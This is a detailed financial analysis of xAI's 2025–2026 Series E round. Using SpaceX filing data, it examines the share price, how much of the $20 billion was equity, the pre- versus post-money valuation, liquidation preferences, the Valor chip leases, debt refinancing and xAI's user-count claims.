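Tesla was also a supplier to xAI. It received $430.1 million in revenue from xAI in 2025, mainly for Megapacks, the large batteries it makes for power grids and data centers. But these sales were too small to explain the investment. For the first quarter of 2026, Tesla (2026) reported $87 million in revenue and $65 million in costs on Megapacks sold to SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, for a gross margin of about 25 percent. At that margin, the 2025 sales to xAI would have earned Tesla about $110 million in gross profit, or roughly 5 percent of the $2 billion it invested. Even if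 xAI would have bought no batteries without the investment, Tesla would have needed almost two decades of such sales to recover its money. Musk's control of both companies is a much stronger reason than the battery sales to doubt that Tesla judged the price independently.

### What investors' own valuations can add

Investors that publish accounts or lists of their holdings also have to estimate what their private shares are worth. In principle, these estimates, called marks, could be used to check the $75.46, since the people who make them have a legal duty to be careful.

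US accounting rules define fair value as the price a holder would receive in an orderly sale. They sort the evidence for it into three levels: prices quoted in an active market, other observable information, and the holder's own assumptions. Tesla placed its SpaceX shares in the middle level and valued them at $2,002 million on March 31, which matches, within rounding, the roughly $2.00 billion it had paid 19 days earlier. Tesla had either repeated its purchase price or used the price of other recent trades in SpaceX shares. Either way, the valuation applied to SpaceX as a whole, of which xAI was only a part.

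Valuations by Fidelity and Baron would be more relevant, because both firms run mutual funds, which must regularly publish their holdings and the value of each. But a fund that bought Series E stock at $75.46 in December and reported it at $75.46 on December 31 would only be repeating what it had paid. A fund with older xAI shares would have to judge how much of the new price also applied to stock with different rights. Fidelity was in that position if it had kept its shares from the 2024 round. Fund managers usually start from the latest deal in this case too, though, so a rise in the reported value of the older shares might only reflect the Series E price.

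A fund's valuation of a private company is independent evidence when the manager departs from the last deal price for its own reasons. Funds had little time to do that with xAI's Series E. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, so a fund that invested in December could value the stock at only two month-ends, December 31 and January 31. After that the fund held SpaceX shares, and any change in its valuation would also reflect the prospects of SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

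## What the share records show about the price and the equity raised

xAI's January announcement gave a total and a list of investors, but no share price and no number of shares. The SpaceX filing has both, in a table of every series of preferred stock that xAI sold. With a little arithmetic, these records show that almost all of the $20 billion was equity and that the $230 billion valuation was almost certainly pre-money.

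### The price of each series

| Series | Year of first sale | Price per share | Shares sold (millions) | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2024 | $11.97 | 584.9 | $7.0 billion |
| C | 2024 | $21.65 | 277.1 | $6.0 billion |
| D | 2025 | $36.56 | 175.0 | $6.4 billion |
| E, up to December 31 | 2025 | $75.46 | 179.2 | $13.5 billion |

The Series D figure includes the shares SpaceX bought. Before these rounds, xAI had issued 1 billion Series A shares at $1 each, and X held a quarter of them.

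xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion in Series B and $6 billion in Series C. The table matches the Series C figure but shows $7.0 billion for Series B, so xAI probably sold another $1 billion of Series B shares after the announcement. Equity alone covered the announced amount in both rounds, which is a reason to expect the same of Series E, though the records also allow a direct check.

In 2025 SpaceX bought xAI common stock from an existing shareholder, very probably at the Series D price of $36.56 a share. The filing lists the purchase as 11.8 million shares for $600 million, which would be $50.85 a share, between the Series D and Series E prices. But SpaceX's accounts generally restate xAI common stock as the number of SpaceX shares it later became. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, or 0.7165 after SpaceX split its stock five for one. If the 11.8 million is restated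 in this way, SpaceX bought about 16.4 million xAI shares, at a price that closely matches Series D.

Musk's pay is further evidence that xAI sold no stock at a $200 billion valuation in September. In November 2025 xAI granted him an award in twelve parts, tied to valuation milestones from $213 billion to $1,313 billion. The milestones are $100 billion apart, so xAI seems to have started from $113 billion, the combined value Musk had announced for xAI and X in March. If investors had just bought stock at a $200 billion valuation, the first milestone would have been an easy target. This evidence is weak, because a company may well set easy targets for the man who controls it.

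### How much of the $20 billion was equity

At the end of 2025, xAI's articles of incorporation allowed it to issue up to 265.0 million Series E shares. At $75.46 each, that comes to $20.0 billion, the amount xAI announced six days later. The match strongly suggests that xAI planned to raise the whole $20 billion by selling stock, though it doesn't show that anyone bought the shares.

Investors already held 179.2 million Series E shares on December 31, worth $13.5 billion at the issue price. SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show the rest, 78 million preferred shares issued for $5,869 million, or about $75 each. The accounts don't name the series, but the price fits Series E and no other series that xAI or SpaceX had sold. The sales must have taken place by February 2, when all of xAI's preferred stock converted into SpaceX shares.

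| | Shares (millions) | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Series E held on December 31, 2025 | 179.2 | $13.5 billion |
| Series E sold between January 1 and February 2, 2026 | 77.8 | $5.9 billion |
| Total sold | 257.0 | $19.4 billion |
| Authorized but not sold | 8.0 | $0.6 billion |

The January buyers paid cash, so xAI did not give those shares to lenders in return for canceling debt. SpaceX's cash flow statement for the quarter shows $8,319 million from selling stock. Series E accounts for $5,869 million of that and Tesla's delayed purchase for $2,000 million, which leaves $450 million from other share sales. xAI doesn't seem to have exchanged shares for debt in 2025 either, since nearly all of the $5 billion it borrowed that June was still outstanding at the end of the year.

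At least 97 percent of the $20 billion was therefore equity. This rules out even the possibility that xAI sold the $15 billion of stock it had first aimed for and borrowed the other $5 billion. xAI also borrowed against equipment in the same months, but that money was in addition to the $20 billion. The first-quarter figures are unaudited, unlike those for December 31, but an error of several billion dollars in a cash sale of shares is very unlikely.

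The remaining $0.6 billion is unexplained. Some investors may have promised money that had not arrived by February 2, or xAI may have rounded up. Only part of Tesla's $2 billion could have filled the gap, because the full amount would have bought 26.5 million shares and only 8.0 million were left under the limit. Most of Tesla's investment was therefore additional to the $20 billion. Including Tesla's investment, investors put about $21.4 billion into xAI at the Series E price.

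xAI called the round complete on January 6, but the filing doesn't give the date of each January sale. All we know is that xAI had sold at least $13.5 billion of the stock by the day of the announcement. The final $5.9 billion could have arrived at any time in the first five weeks of the year.

### Whether $230 billion was pre-money or post-money

CNBC reported in November that the $230 billion valuation was pre-money, but most later accounts didn't say whether it was pre-money or post-money. One way to check is to divide $230 billion by the share price of $75.46, which gives 3,048 million shares. The table shows what that number implies in each case.

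| | $230 billion is pre-money | $230 billion is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares before the round | 3,048 million | 2,783 million |
| New Series E shares | 265 million | 265 million |
| Shares after the round | 3,313 million | 3,048 million |
| Value before the round | $230 billion | $210 billion |
| Value after the round | $250 billion | $230 billion |

SpaceX's purchase of xAI on February 2 gives a good estimate of how many shares xAI had after the round. SpaceX issued 443.4 million pre-split shares at a rate of 0.1433 for each xAI share, which means it acquired 3,094 million xAI shares this way. It also paid $2,947 million in cash, mostly to current and former staff who chose $75.46 a share instead of SpaceX stock. That corresponds to another 39 million shares. The total is 3,133 million xAI shares, worth $236 billion at the Series E price.

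This is already 85 million more shares than xAI could have had if $230 billion was the post-money valuation. It is also an undercount, because some xAI shares received nothing in the merger. SpaceX owned about 71 million of them, 54.9 million in Series D and the 16.4 million common shares it had bought for $600 million, and it did not pay itself for these. But in January they were ordinary outside holdings, so any count of xAI's shares would have included them. The post-money valuation could have been $230 billion only if the count left out about 156 million shares, worth almost $12 billion.

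xAI's post-money valuation was about $250 billion, so headlines that valued it at $230 billion after the round were about 8 percent too low. Treating $230 billion as the pre-money valuation agrees with the only report that specified the basis. Treating it as post-money requires assuming that the share count included only issued shares and left out staff awards and warrants, some of which turned into SpaceX shares in the merger. Investors normally use the fully diluted count, which includes them.

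### From $236 billion to $250 billion

The merger accounts for $236 billion, which leaves a gap of about $14 billion. The filing explains much of it.

| | xAI shares (millions) | Value at $75.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged for SpaceX shares | 3,094 | $233.5 billion |
| Exchanged for cash | 39 | $2.9 billion |
| Tesla's pending purchase | 27 | $2.0 billion |
| Series D shares owned by SpaceX | 55 | $4.1 billion |
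| Common shares owned by SpaceX | 16 | $1.2 billion |
| Staff awards not yet turned into shares (estimate) | 80 | $6.0 billion |
| Total | 3,311 | $249.8 billion |

The filing describes the 3.8 million SpaceX shares issued to Tesla in March separately from the 443.4 million, so that number probably does not include them. Another passage includes them in the merger total, but it rounds the total to 1.6 billion post-split shares, which is too imprecise to show whether the 443.4 million includes them.

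The estimate for staff awards is the least certain number in the table. Staff who held unexercised options or unvested stock in xAI received equivalent awards in SpaceX, and the filing doesn't separate these from the awards SpaceX had given its own staff. The class of stock offers a clue, because xAI's awards became awards of Class A or Class B shares, while SpaceX seems to have granted its own staff mainly a third class without votes. On March 31, options and stock units covered about 57 million Class A shares, equivalent to 80 million xAI shares. Some of these awards could belong to SpaceX's staff, and the estimate leaves out any xAI awards in Class B.

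The near-perfect match with $250 billion is partly luck. Most of Tesla's purchase came on top of the $20 billion, so the total to match is closer to 3,330 million shares than 3,313 million. Musk's award might also add to the count. SpaceX later canceled shares that Musk had earned by reaching the first milestone, and one percent of $213 billion would be about 28 million shares at $75.46. Including them would bring the total to about 3,340 million. Each of these adjustments changes the result by at most about 1 percent.

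The table omits two larger blocks of stock. The first is 250 million Series A shares held by X, which had belonged to xAI since March 2025, so no one outside the group had a claim on them. The second is stock reserved for future staff awards. SpaceX's accounts show 161 million Class A shares reserved for such awards at the end of 2025. If all of them came from xAI's plans, they would correspond to about 225 million xAI shares and add $17 billion to the valuation. Some definitions of a fully diluted count include such a reserve, but the $230 billion valuation apparently did not, since including it would push the total well past 3,313 million shares.

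### Why the valuation grew faster than the share price

xAI's valuation after Series B in May 2024 was about $24 billion. A headline could therefore say that the company's value had risen 9.6 times by January 2026, from $24 billion to $230 billion. But the first figure is post-money and the second is pre-money. If both are post-money, the rise is from $24 billion to $250 billion, or 10.4 times.

Investors in Series B paid $11.97 a share in 2024, and the Series E price was $75.46, or 6.3 times as much. The valuation grew about tenfold between the two rounds. The growth beyond the rise in share price came from new shares.

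The invented company from the first section has 110 shares at $2 each, so its valuation is $220. Suppose it buys another business that is also worth $220 and pays with 110 new shares. Its valuation doubles to $440, but each share is still worth $2, so the old shareholders are no richer.

A $24 billion valuation at $11.97 a share implies about 2,005 million shares. After Series E there were about 3,313 million, or 1.65 times as many. Multiplying 6.3 by 1.65 gives the 10.4. Series C, D and E account for 717 million of the roughly 1,300 million new shares.

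Most of the others went to the owners of X. The filing gives the exchange ratio in that merger but not the number of shares, so we estimate it. If the merger valued xAI's stock at $36.56 a share, as the broker's listing implies, X's $33 billion of equity became about 900 million xAI shares. The 250 million Series A shares that X held stopped counting at the same time, so the net increase was about 650 million. That is slightly more than the 590 million shares left to explain, but the $24 billion is rounded, and an error of half a billion dollars in it would shift the result by about 40 million shares.

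Between the merger with X and Series E, by contrast, the valuation and the share price both slightly more than doubled. The valuation rose from $113 billion to $230 billion, and the share price from $36.56 to $75.46. Nearly all of this later growth was a real gain for existing shareholders, provided that $75.46 was a fair price. Someone who bought Series D shares in mid-2025 had doubled their money on paper by the end of the year.

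### What Series E investors would get in a cheap sale

The calculations so far value every share at $75.46, but investors paid that price for Series E stock, which carries a liquidation preference. If xAI were sold at a low price, they could take back their $75.46 a share or convert to common stock, but not both. Some companies let investors collect their preference and then take part of what remains, which leaves less for common shareholders.

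The table below shows how much shareholders would receive per share if xAI were sold at different prices, after it had paid its debts. It assumes 3,313 million shares, including 265 million Series E shares.

| Sale price of xAI | Series E share | Common share | Common share if there were no preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $75.46 | $75.46 | $75.46 |
| $200 billion | $75.46 | $59.06 | $60.37 |
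| $150 billion | $75.46 | $42.65 | $45.28 |
| $100 billion | $75.46 | $25.62 | $30.18 |

In a sale at $150 billion, Series E investors would lose nothing, while common shareholders would get 43 percent less per share than the Series E price. Most of that loss would come from the low sale price. The Series E preference would reduce the payout on each common share by another $2.63, a small amount because Series E makes up only 8 percent of xAI's stock. At $100 billion, Series D investors would also do better by taking their original $36.56 a share, so preferences would reduce the payout to common shareholders a little more.

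Common shareholders would get nothing only if xAI sold for less than about $40 billion, roughly what preferred investors had paid in total. Below that price, it would also matter whether some preferred series had to be paid before others. The filing ranks SpaceX's own preferred stock, with most later series paid before earlier ones, but gives no ranking for xAI's, so xAI's series probably ranked equally.

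Series E's other rights were probably worth little. Its holders were entitled to dividends of $3.77 a share per year, or 5 percent of the price, before common shareholders received any. But the board did not have to declare dividends, unpaid ones did not accumulate, and xAI had declared none by the end of 2025. Holders would also get more common stock for each preferred share if xAI later issued shares on certain unfavorable terms. The filing calls this protection "customary" and doesn't give the formula.

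### How much the preference inflates the valuation

Common shares lack this protection, so counting them at the Series E price makes the $250 billion too high. Gornall and Strebulaev found an average excess of 48 percent at the companies they studied.

Suppose investors in January thought there was a one in ten chance that someone would buy xAI for $150 billion, and that in every other case common and preferred shares would be worth the same. In that sale, a Series E share would bring $32.81 more than a common share. A tenth of that is $3.28, so if a Series E share was worth $75.46, a common share would be worth $72.18. Across the 3,048 million shares outside Series E, the difference adds up to $10 billion. xAI would then be worth $240 billion, and the $250 billion headline valuation would be about 4 percent too high.

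With more pessimistic investors, the effect is larger. A one in four chance of a sale at $100 billion would make the headline about 18 percent too high. To reach the 48 percent average, investors would have had to think that a sale at $100 billion was more likely than not, and it is hard to believe that they would have paid $75.46 a share if they thought so. (This is a rough calculation with two outcomes. Gornall and Strebulaev use a full valuation model.)

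Even these estimates may be too high, because the preference applies only if the company is sold or wound up. If xAI had listed its shares in a large enough offering, Series E would have automatically converted to common stock and lost the preference. A listing at a low price would then have hurt Series E investors as much as other shareholders. How far this lowers the estimates depends on the conditions for automatic conversion, which the filing refers to but doesn't list. If one of them was a minimum share price, Series E investors could have blocked a listing below that price, and their protection would have been worth more.

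The liquidation preference was probably a small problem for xAI, making the $250 billion too high by perhaps 5 to 20 percent. Whether $75.46 was a sensible price for a Series E share matters much more. If investors overpaid by half because they were too optimistic about AI, correcting for the preference would not reveal it.

Series E investors never had to invoke the preference. In the merger, every class of xAI stock, common and preferred, received the same 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and staff could sell common shares for $75.46 in cash, the full Series E price. The preference could still have had value in January, when investors didn't know whether they would need it. It may also have influenced the merger terms. If xAI's articles treated the merger as a sale of the company, Series E investors could have demanded $75.46 a share before common shareholders got anything. Musk, who controlled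 both companies, would then have had a reason not to set the price lower, whatever he thought xAI was worth.

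## What the accounts show about borrowing, leases and spending

Series E was almost entirely equity, but at the end of 2025 xAI and X also owed about $22 billion between them, most of it at interest rates above 9 percent. The accounts in the SpaceX filing give details of each loan and show what xAI spent its money on.

### What xAI and X owed

xAI borrowed $5 billion in June 2025, around the time it was selling Series D shares. Of this, $4 billion carried a fixed interest rate of 12.5 percent. The rest had a floating rate, set at 7.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on overnight loans backed by US government debt.

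X brought with it about $12.5 billion of debt from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. In 2025, X took out the $5,966 million loan in the table below to pay off short-term loans from that purchase. The interest rate on half of those short-term loans could have risen to 13 percent.

| Debt on December 31, 2025 | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| xAI notes and fixed-rate loan (June 2025) | $4.0 billion | 12.5% |
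| xAI floating-rate loan (June 2025) | $1.0 billion | SOFR + 7.25 points |
| X loan from 2022 | About $6.5 billion | SOFR + 6.5 points |
| X loan from 2025 | $6.0 billion | 9.5% |
| Equipment lease with Valor | $4.5 billion | About 10% (estimate) |

The last row shows a rental agreement that SpaceX accounts for as a loan. Its rate is an estimate based on the $66 million of interest that SpaceX recorded on it for roughly the last seven weeks of the year.

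SpaceX's other businesses had almost no debt. Pau and Weinberg, in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year*, reported that the combined company's debt grew from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025. xAI's June borrowing and the Valor lease account for all of the growth. The $23 billion also includes about $1 billion of other leases.

### High interest rates and a rising share price

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, called the 12.5 percent rate "distressed-borrower pricing". The rate was high. xAI borrowed at 7.25 percentage points above SOFR in June 2025, while SpaceX borrowed at 0.75 to 1.75 points above it in March 2026.

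If the lenders expected to recover half their money if xAI defaulted, the extra 7.25 percent a year would roughly make up for a one-in-seven chance of default each year. They probably thought the risk was lower, because they wanted to make a profit and not just break even.

Over the same months, xAI's share price doubled. A company with very uncertain prospects can have expensive shares and expensive debt at once, even if lenders and shareholders agree about those prospects. This is because shareholders gain more the better the company does, while lenders are owed a fixed amount. If a company has an even chance of being worth $500 or nothing in a year, its shares are worth about $250 today. Someone who lends it $10 has an even chance of losing it all, so they would have to charge 100 percent interest to break even.

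The interest rates are still some evidence against the valuation. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion when he merged the companies in March 2025, and three months later it borrowed $5 billion. If lenders had believed that a buyer would pay anything like $80 billion, they would have seen little risk, since xAI could lose nine-tenths of its value and still be worth more than it owed. But they charged 12.5 percent. They may have thought that xAI could lose all its value if Grok fell behind, or that it could borrow much more before it got into trouble. The rate may also reflect xAI's lack of earnings, since lenders usually want a borrower to pay interest out of what it earns.

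Lenders' views of xAI improved only a little by the end of the year. SpaceX estimated that xAI's $3 billion of notes were worth $3,173 million on December 31, or about 106 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would have earned just under 11 percent a year until 2030, which is lower than 12.5 percent but still a rate that risky borrowers pay.

### How the Valor leases work

xAI also obtained chips without paying for them up front. Valor Equity Partners, one of the Series E investors, set up a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure to buy AI hardware and rent it out. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a one-page summary from the investment firm that lent most of the money, gives the terms of a deal from February 2026. Together with the SpaceX filing, it shows how the arrangement works:

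1. Valor's fund creates a separate company for the deal. The fund's investors put in $1.9 billion and Apollo lends $3.5 billion.
2. The new company spends the $5.4 billion on Nvidia chips and related equipment.
3. CTC, a subsidiary of xAI, rents the equipment for five years. On top of the rent it pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance (a "triple net" lease).
4. SpaceX guarantees the rent, so it has to pay if CTC does not.
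5. Valor's company uses the rent to pay Apollo, and what is left goes to the fund's investors, who own the equipment.

CTC has signed three such leases.

| Signed | Total rent | Debt in SpaceX's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, amended in November | $6,986 million | $4.5 billion on December 31, 2025 |
| January 2026, amended in February | $6,633 million | $5.4 billion when first recorded |
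| April 2026 | $6,587 million | Signed after the latest accounts in the filing |

The equipment in the first lease seems to have cost $5.4 billion too. Apollo (2026) announced on January 7 that it had led a $3.5 billion financing for a purchase of that size, with Nvidia as an anchor investor in the fund. CTC paid $885 million in rent in 2025, and nearly all of it went toward the debt rather than interest, so the debt had fallen to $4.5 billion by the end of the year. CTC paid another $1.917 billion from January through April 2026. Within about six months of the first lease, it had paid 14 percent of the rent on all three, although each appears to run for five years.

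SpaceX's guarantee made borrowing cheaper in the second deal. Apollo bought the debt behind the first lease in December, when xAI was still a separate company. It paid about 99 cents on the dollar for debt with a coupon (annual interest) of roughly 10 percent, according to Private Equity Wire's *Apollo makes $250m in unrealised gains from xAI*. The debt in the February deal paid 7.375 percent, and Apollo attributes that debt's investment-grade rating to the guarantee. The lender, the tenant and the size of the loan were the same, so SpaceX's backing was probably worth about 2.6 percentage points, or some $90 million a year on $3.5 billion. Series E had also closed between the two deals, which may have made lenders more comfortable. Catenaa's *Apollo Nets $250Mn In Paper Profits From xAI Support* (2026) reported that the price of the older debt rose to as much as 106 cents on the dollar after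 SpaceX bought xAI.

xAI could get this kind of financing without SpaceX, but only at a higher price. CTC signed the first lease months before SpaceX owned xAI, with a guarantee from another xAI company, X.AI Corp. Roytburg reads SpaceX's guarantee as a sign that xAI could not have gotten such financing on its own credit, but the first lease is evidence against that.

### Why the accounts treat the leases as debt

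In a normal sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment it owns, removes it from its books and pays rent to the new owner. US accounting rules recognize the sale only if the buyer takes control of the equipment. If the seller keeps the equipment for nearly all of its useful life, the rules treat the buyer's payment as a loan, the equipment as collateral, and the rent as interest and repayment. The equipment then stays on the seller's books. Accountants call this a "failed" sale-leaseback, even if the deal went as planned.

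SpaceX put the Valor leases in this category because the rental terms would have made them finance leases, which pass most of an asset's use and value to the tenant. Why CTC counts as a seller is less clear, since Apollo describes Valor's company as buying the chips directly from the manufacturer. CTC may have controlled the equipment before Valor's company took over the purchase, which can count as a sale by CTC under the rules.

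Roytburg goes further and says xAI and SpaceX designed the leases to keep the financing off the balance sheet, but the auditor, PwC, refused to allow it. This is an inference, and the accounting rules make it doubtful. Companies must also list ordinary finance leases as liabilities, and SpaceX's balance sheet includes $1.2 billion of them. Its accounts would have shown a large obligation to Valor whether or not the deal was treated as a failed sale.

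The classification supports counting the leases with xAI's loans when judging how much it owed in January 2026. Early press coverage gave a different impression. Quartz wrote in October 2025 that Valor's vehicle, and not xAI, would carry the debt. That is legally true of Apollo's loan, which Valor's company has to repay, but CTC owes the rent that pays for it and can't hand the chips back after a year if Grok is doing badly.

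### Valor's several roles

Antonio Gracias, Valor's founder, is an old friend of Musk and a director of SpaceX. His firm gains from higher rent at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders, to whom he has a duty.

Valor also owns shares in SpaceX, but that does little to align the two interests. Its entities held 7.3 percent of the main class of shares before the stock market listing, so they lose at most about seven cents as shareholders for every dollar of excess rent.

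Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, told Roytburg that the leases were the worst deal with an insider she had seen. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, noted that SpaceX states in its filing that its commercial agreements with Tesla are on terms "no less favorable" than an outsider would get, but makes no such statement about Valor.

The missing phrase doesn't prove that xAI overpaid. Apollo supplied about two-thirds of the money, at an interest rate in line with what xAI and SpaceX paid other lenders. It is less clear whether xAI overpaid for the other third. According to Wallstreetcn's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips* (2026), investors in the second deal expected to earn more than 22 percent a year in the base case and about 17 percent in a bad one. Apollo's loan pays 7.375 percent, so these must be the returns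 of the investors in Valor's fund. Those investors bear the risk that five-year-old chips will be worth very little, and 22 percent may be fair compensation for it. The total rent isn't enough to judge whether xAI overpaid, because the return also depends on when CTC pays and what the chips sell for afterwards.

### The October 2025 package and other sums of $20 billion

The Valor leases are very probably how xAI and Valor carried out a plan that Bloomberg reported in October 2025. Under that plan, a separate vehicle would raise $20 billion of equity and debt to buy chips for xAI.

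The names, dates and proportions in the accounts are consistent. CTC signed the first lease on October 12, four days after Bloomberg's story. Free Malaysia Today's longer version of that story listed Valor, Apollo and Nvidia among the participants, and all three took part in the first deal. Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills"* (2025) reported that month that Valor was raising the $20 billion. Equity was to make up 37.5 percent of the October package and made up 35 percent of the February deal. *Apollo Nears $3 Billion Chip-Funding Deal Tied to XAI* (Kruppa, 2026) first reported Apollo's second loan, which Wallstreetcn's summary described as part of a larger effort to raise $20 billion for xAI's data centers.

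People understandably confused this package with Series E. Both came to $20 billion, Valor and Nvidia invested in both, and Apollo announced its first loan the day after xAI announced the round. The rent on the three leases totals a similar $20.2 billion, and SpaceX later borrowed $20 billion from banks.

| Sum | Who pays whom | In return for |
|---|---|---|
| Series E, January 2026 | Investors pay xAI | New xAI shares |
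| Chip package, reported in October 2025 | Investors and lenders pay Valor's vehicles | A stake in the chips and the rent, or interest |
| Rent on the three leases | xAI's subsidiary pays Valor | Use of the chips for about five years |
| Bridge loan, March 2026 | Banks pay SpaceX | Repayment with interest |

Only the first of these sums is relevant to the valuation. Investors in Valor's fund bought a share of the chips and a claim on the rent, so they could do well even if xAI's shares fell by half, as long as xAI could pay its bills for five years. The Nvidia investment of up to $2 billion that Bloomberg reported was also part of the chip package, so it doesn't show how much Nvidia paid for Series E shares.

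xAI raised about $20 billion in Series E that it could keep, and the chip package gave it the use of chips that it had to pay for monthly. Adding the two together and saying that xAI raised $40 billion would also be misleading.

### Where the money went

The figures below are for SpaceX's AI segment, so they also cover X.

| AI segment ($ millions) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
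| Revenue | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 | 818 |
| Research and development | 186 | 1,176 | 5,064 | 2,379 |
| Operating loss | 3,973 | 1,561 | 6,355 | 2,469 |
| Capital spending | 463 | 5,633 | 12,727 | 7,723 |

Nearly all of the 2023 loss was a non-cash write-down of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the network X. Almost all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing on X. Revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025, while research spending more than quadrupled.

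xAI's $6.4 billion operating loss in 2025 overstates the cost of running its daily business. The loss includes $3.6 billion of depreciation, which spreads the cost of past purchases over several years, $1.1 billion of pay in shares, and $0.5 billion of restructuring charges at X. Without these items, the loss was $1.2 billion. Capital spending, mostly on chips, buildings and power for the data centers, was by far the largest use of cash. It came to $12.7 billion, four times the segment's revenue.

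Even this figure lags behind what xAI was buying, because it counts equipment only when the company pays for it. At the end of 2025, SpaceX as a whole had $7.1 billion of unpaid bills for equipment and construction, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. SpaceX does not break this total down by segment, but AI accounted for most of its capital spending.

However, the figure probably includes chips that Valor's fund paid for. SpaceX took in $16.1 billion from borrowing in 2025. xAI's June debt and X's new loan account for $11.0 billion of that, and the remaining $5.1 billion is close to the price of the equipment in the first lease. The accounts apparently record the $5.1 billion as a loan to xAI, which xAI then spent on chips.

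### How long $20 billion would last

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the money from Series E would last. The calculation assumes that xAI had no other cash, that revenue and costs stayed the same, and that all the interest SpaceX paid in 2025 ($1.5 billion) or recorded in the first quarter of 2026 ($0.7 billion) was on xAI's and X's debt. It excludes depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring charges from the operating loss. It also leaves out debt repayments, except those on the Valor leases in the third row.

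| Pace of spending | Cash needed | $20 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | $15.4 billion a year | About 15 months |
| First quarter of 2026 | $9.0 billion a quarter | Just under 7 months |
| The same, with Valor's fund buying $5.4 billion of chips each quarter | $4.5 billion a quarter | About 13 months |
| The same, with no capital spending and no new leases | $1.3 billion a quarter | About 4 years |

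The third row is closest to what xAI was doing, since it signed about one Valor lease a quarter, though each new lease would add to the rent. The last row shows that xAI could have covered its spending from the round for years if it had chosen to stop building, but it would then have had trouble keeping up with rivals that were still adding computing power.

The estimate also helps check Bloomberg's disputed figure of $1 billion a month for xAI's spending. The accounts imply spending of about $1.3 billion a month for all of 2025 and $3 billion a month in early 2026. These figures make Bloomberg's number look reasonable, but they don't prove it right, because they also include X and its interest payments.

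An investor who paid $75.46 a share in January was therefore relying on xAI to find more money within about a year. Selling more shares would shrink the investor's stake, and borrowing would add lenders whom xAI would have to pay before its shareholders.

Spending sped up after SpaceX took over xAI. The AI segment's capital spending was $15.8 billion in the second quarter, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and $16.4 billion in the third, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That brought the nine-month total to $40 billion, twice the size of the Series E round. xAI would probably have spent less on its own, without SpaceX's satellite internet profits or the money from its stock market listing.

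The data centers have also begun to earn money, which the 2025 accounts gave no sign of. The AI segment's revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter to $2,561 million in the second, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) put it at $7.56 billion in the third. Much of the growth came from renting computing capacity to other AI companies, including Anthropic, which signed its contract in May. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that one customer, apparently Anthropic, brought in 19.5 percent of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue. That is about $1.5 billion, or 60 percent of the AI segment's revenue. Either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice, so this income is less secure than the rent xAI owes Valor.

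### The March 2026 refinancing

SpaceX took on xAI's and X's debts when it bought xAI in February. This immediately put SpaceX in technical default on its own $1.5 billion credit line, because xAI's subsidiaries owed more than the credit line's terms allowed. The banks waived the breach on March 2.

On the same day, SpaceX replaced the expensive debt with a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company arranges longer-term financing. It used the proceeds to pay off all of xAI's June 2025 borrowing and both of X's large loans. This cost $18.9 billion, including $1.16 billion in penalties for early repayment. The Valor leases stayed in place, and SpaceX still owed $9.0 billion on the first two at the end of March.

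SpaceX paid a $518 million penalty for repaying xAI's notes early. That was 17 percent of the amount owed, although the filing describes the penalty as 6.25 percent, which would be $188 million. Many bonds have a clause that requires a borrower who repays very early to pay most of the interest it would have owed up to a set date. xAI's notes probably had such a clause, because it would produce a penalty of almost exactly 17 percent if the date was July 2027.

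Repaying early made sense if SpaceX could keep borrowing cheaply. With SOFR steady at 4 percent, the old loans would have cost about $1.9 billion a year in interest, while $18.9 billion of the bridge loan would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion. The savings would cover the penalties in 14 to 18 months.

The bridge loan runs for 18 months, or two years if SpaceX uses both of its options to extend. It replaced debt that was mostly due in 2029 and 2030. The interest rate is less than half that of the old debt, but SpaceX has to repay or replace the loan by March 2028 at the latest.

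## How the claim of 600 million users compares with later filings

xAI's January 2026 announcement contained no revenue or profit figures. The main measure it gave of the size of the business was a count of users: "our reach spans approximately 600 million monthly active users" across X and Grok. xAI did not define the term, give a date for the count, or separate Grok's users from those of X.

In its filing, SpaceX counted about 520 million users on December 31, 2025, six days before the announcement, and only 89 million of them had used Grok's AI features.

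| | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users of X and Grok combined | 520 million | 550 million |
| Those who used Grok's AI features | 89 million | 117 million |
| Those who did not (by subtraction) | 431 million | 433 million |
| Accounts active in the past 12 months | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |

xAI's claim was therefore 15 percent higher than SpaceX's count for almost the same date, and 9 percent higher than the count three months later. Some press accounts made the comparison less clear by treating the combined number as X's own. Social Media Today and Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, both gave X about 550 million users, but that total includes people who use only Grok.

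The number of people who used X but not Grok barely changed in early 2026, while Grok gained 28 million users. Some of the new Grok users may have been new to both services. Others may have been X users who tried Grok for the first time, which they could do without a download because Grok is built into X.

### How SpaceX counts a user

SpaceX counts any registered user who was active at least once in 30 days, so someone who opens X once a month counts as much as someone who spends two hours a day on it. The count includes use on web browsers and mobile apps. SpaceX uses sign-in data to identify people who use both X and Grok, and it identifies Grok users by the source of the requests that reach its servers.

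The 89 million probably include many people who used Grok only inside X, but the definition leaves out anyone who talks to Grok only in a Tesla and the customers of businesses that build Grok into their own software.

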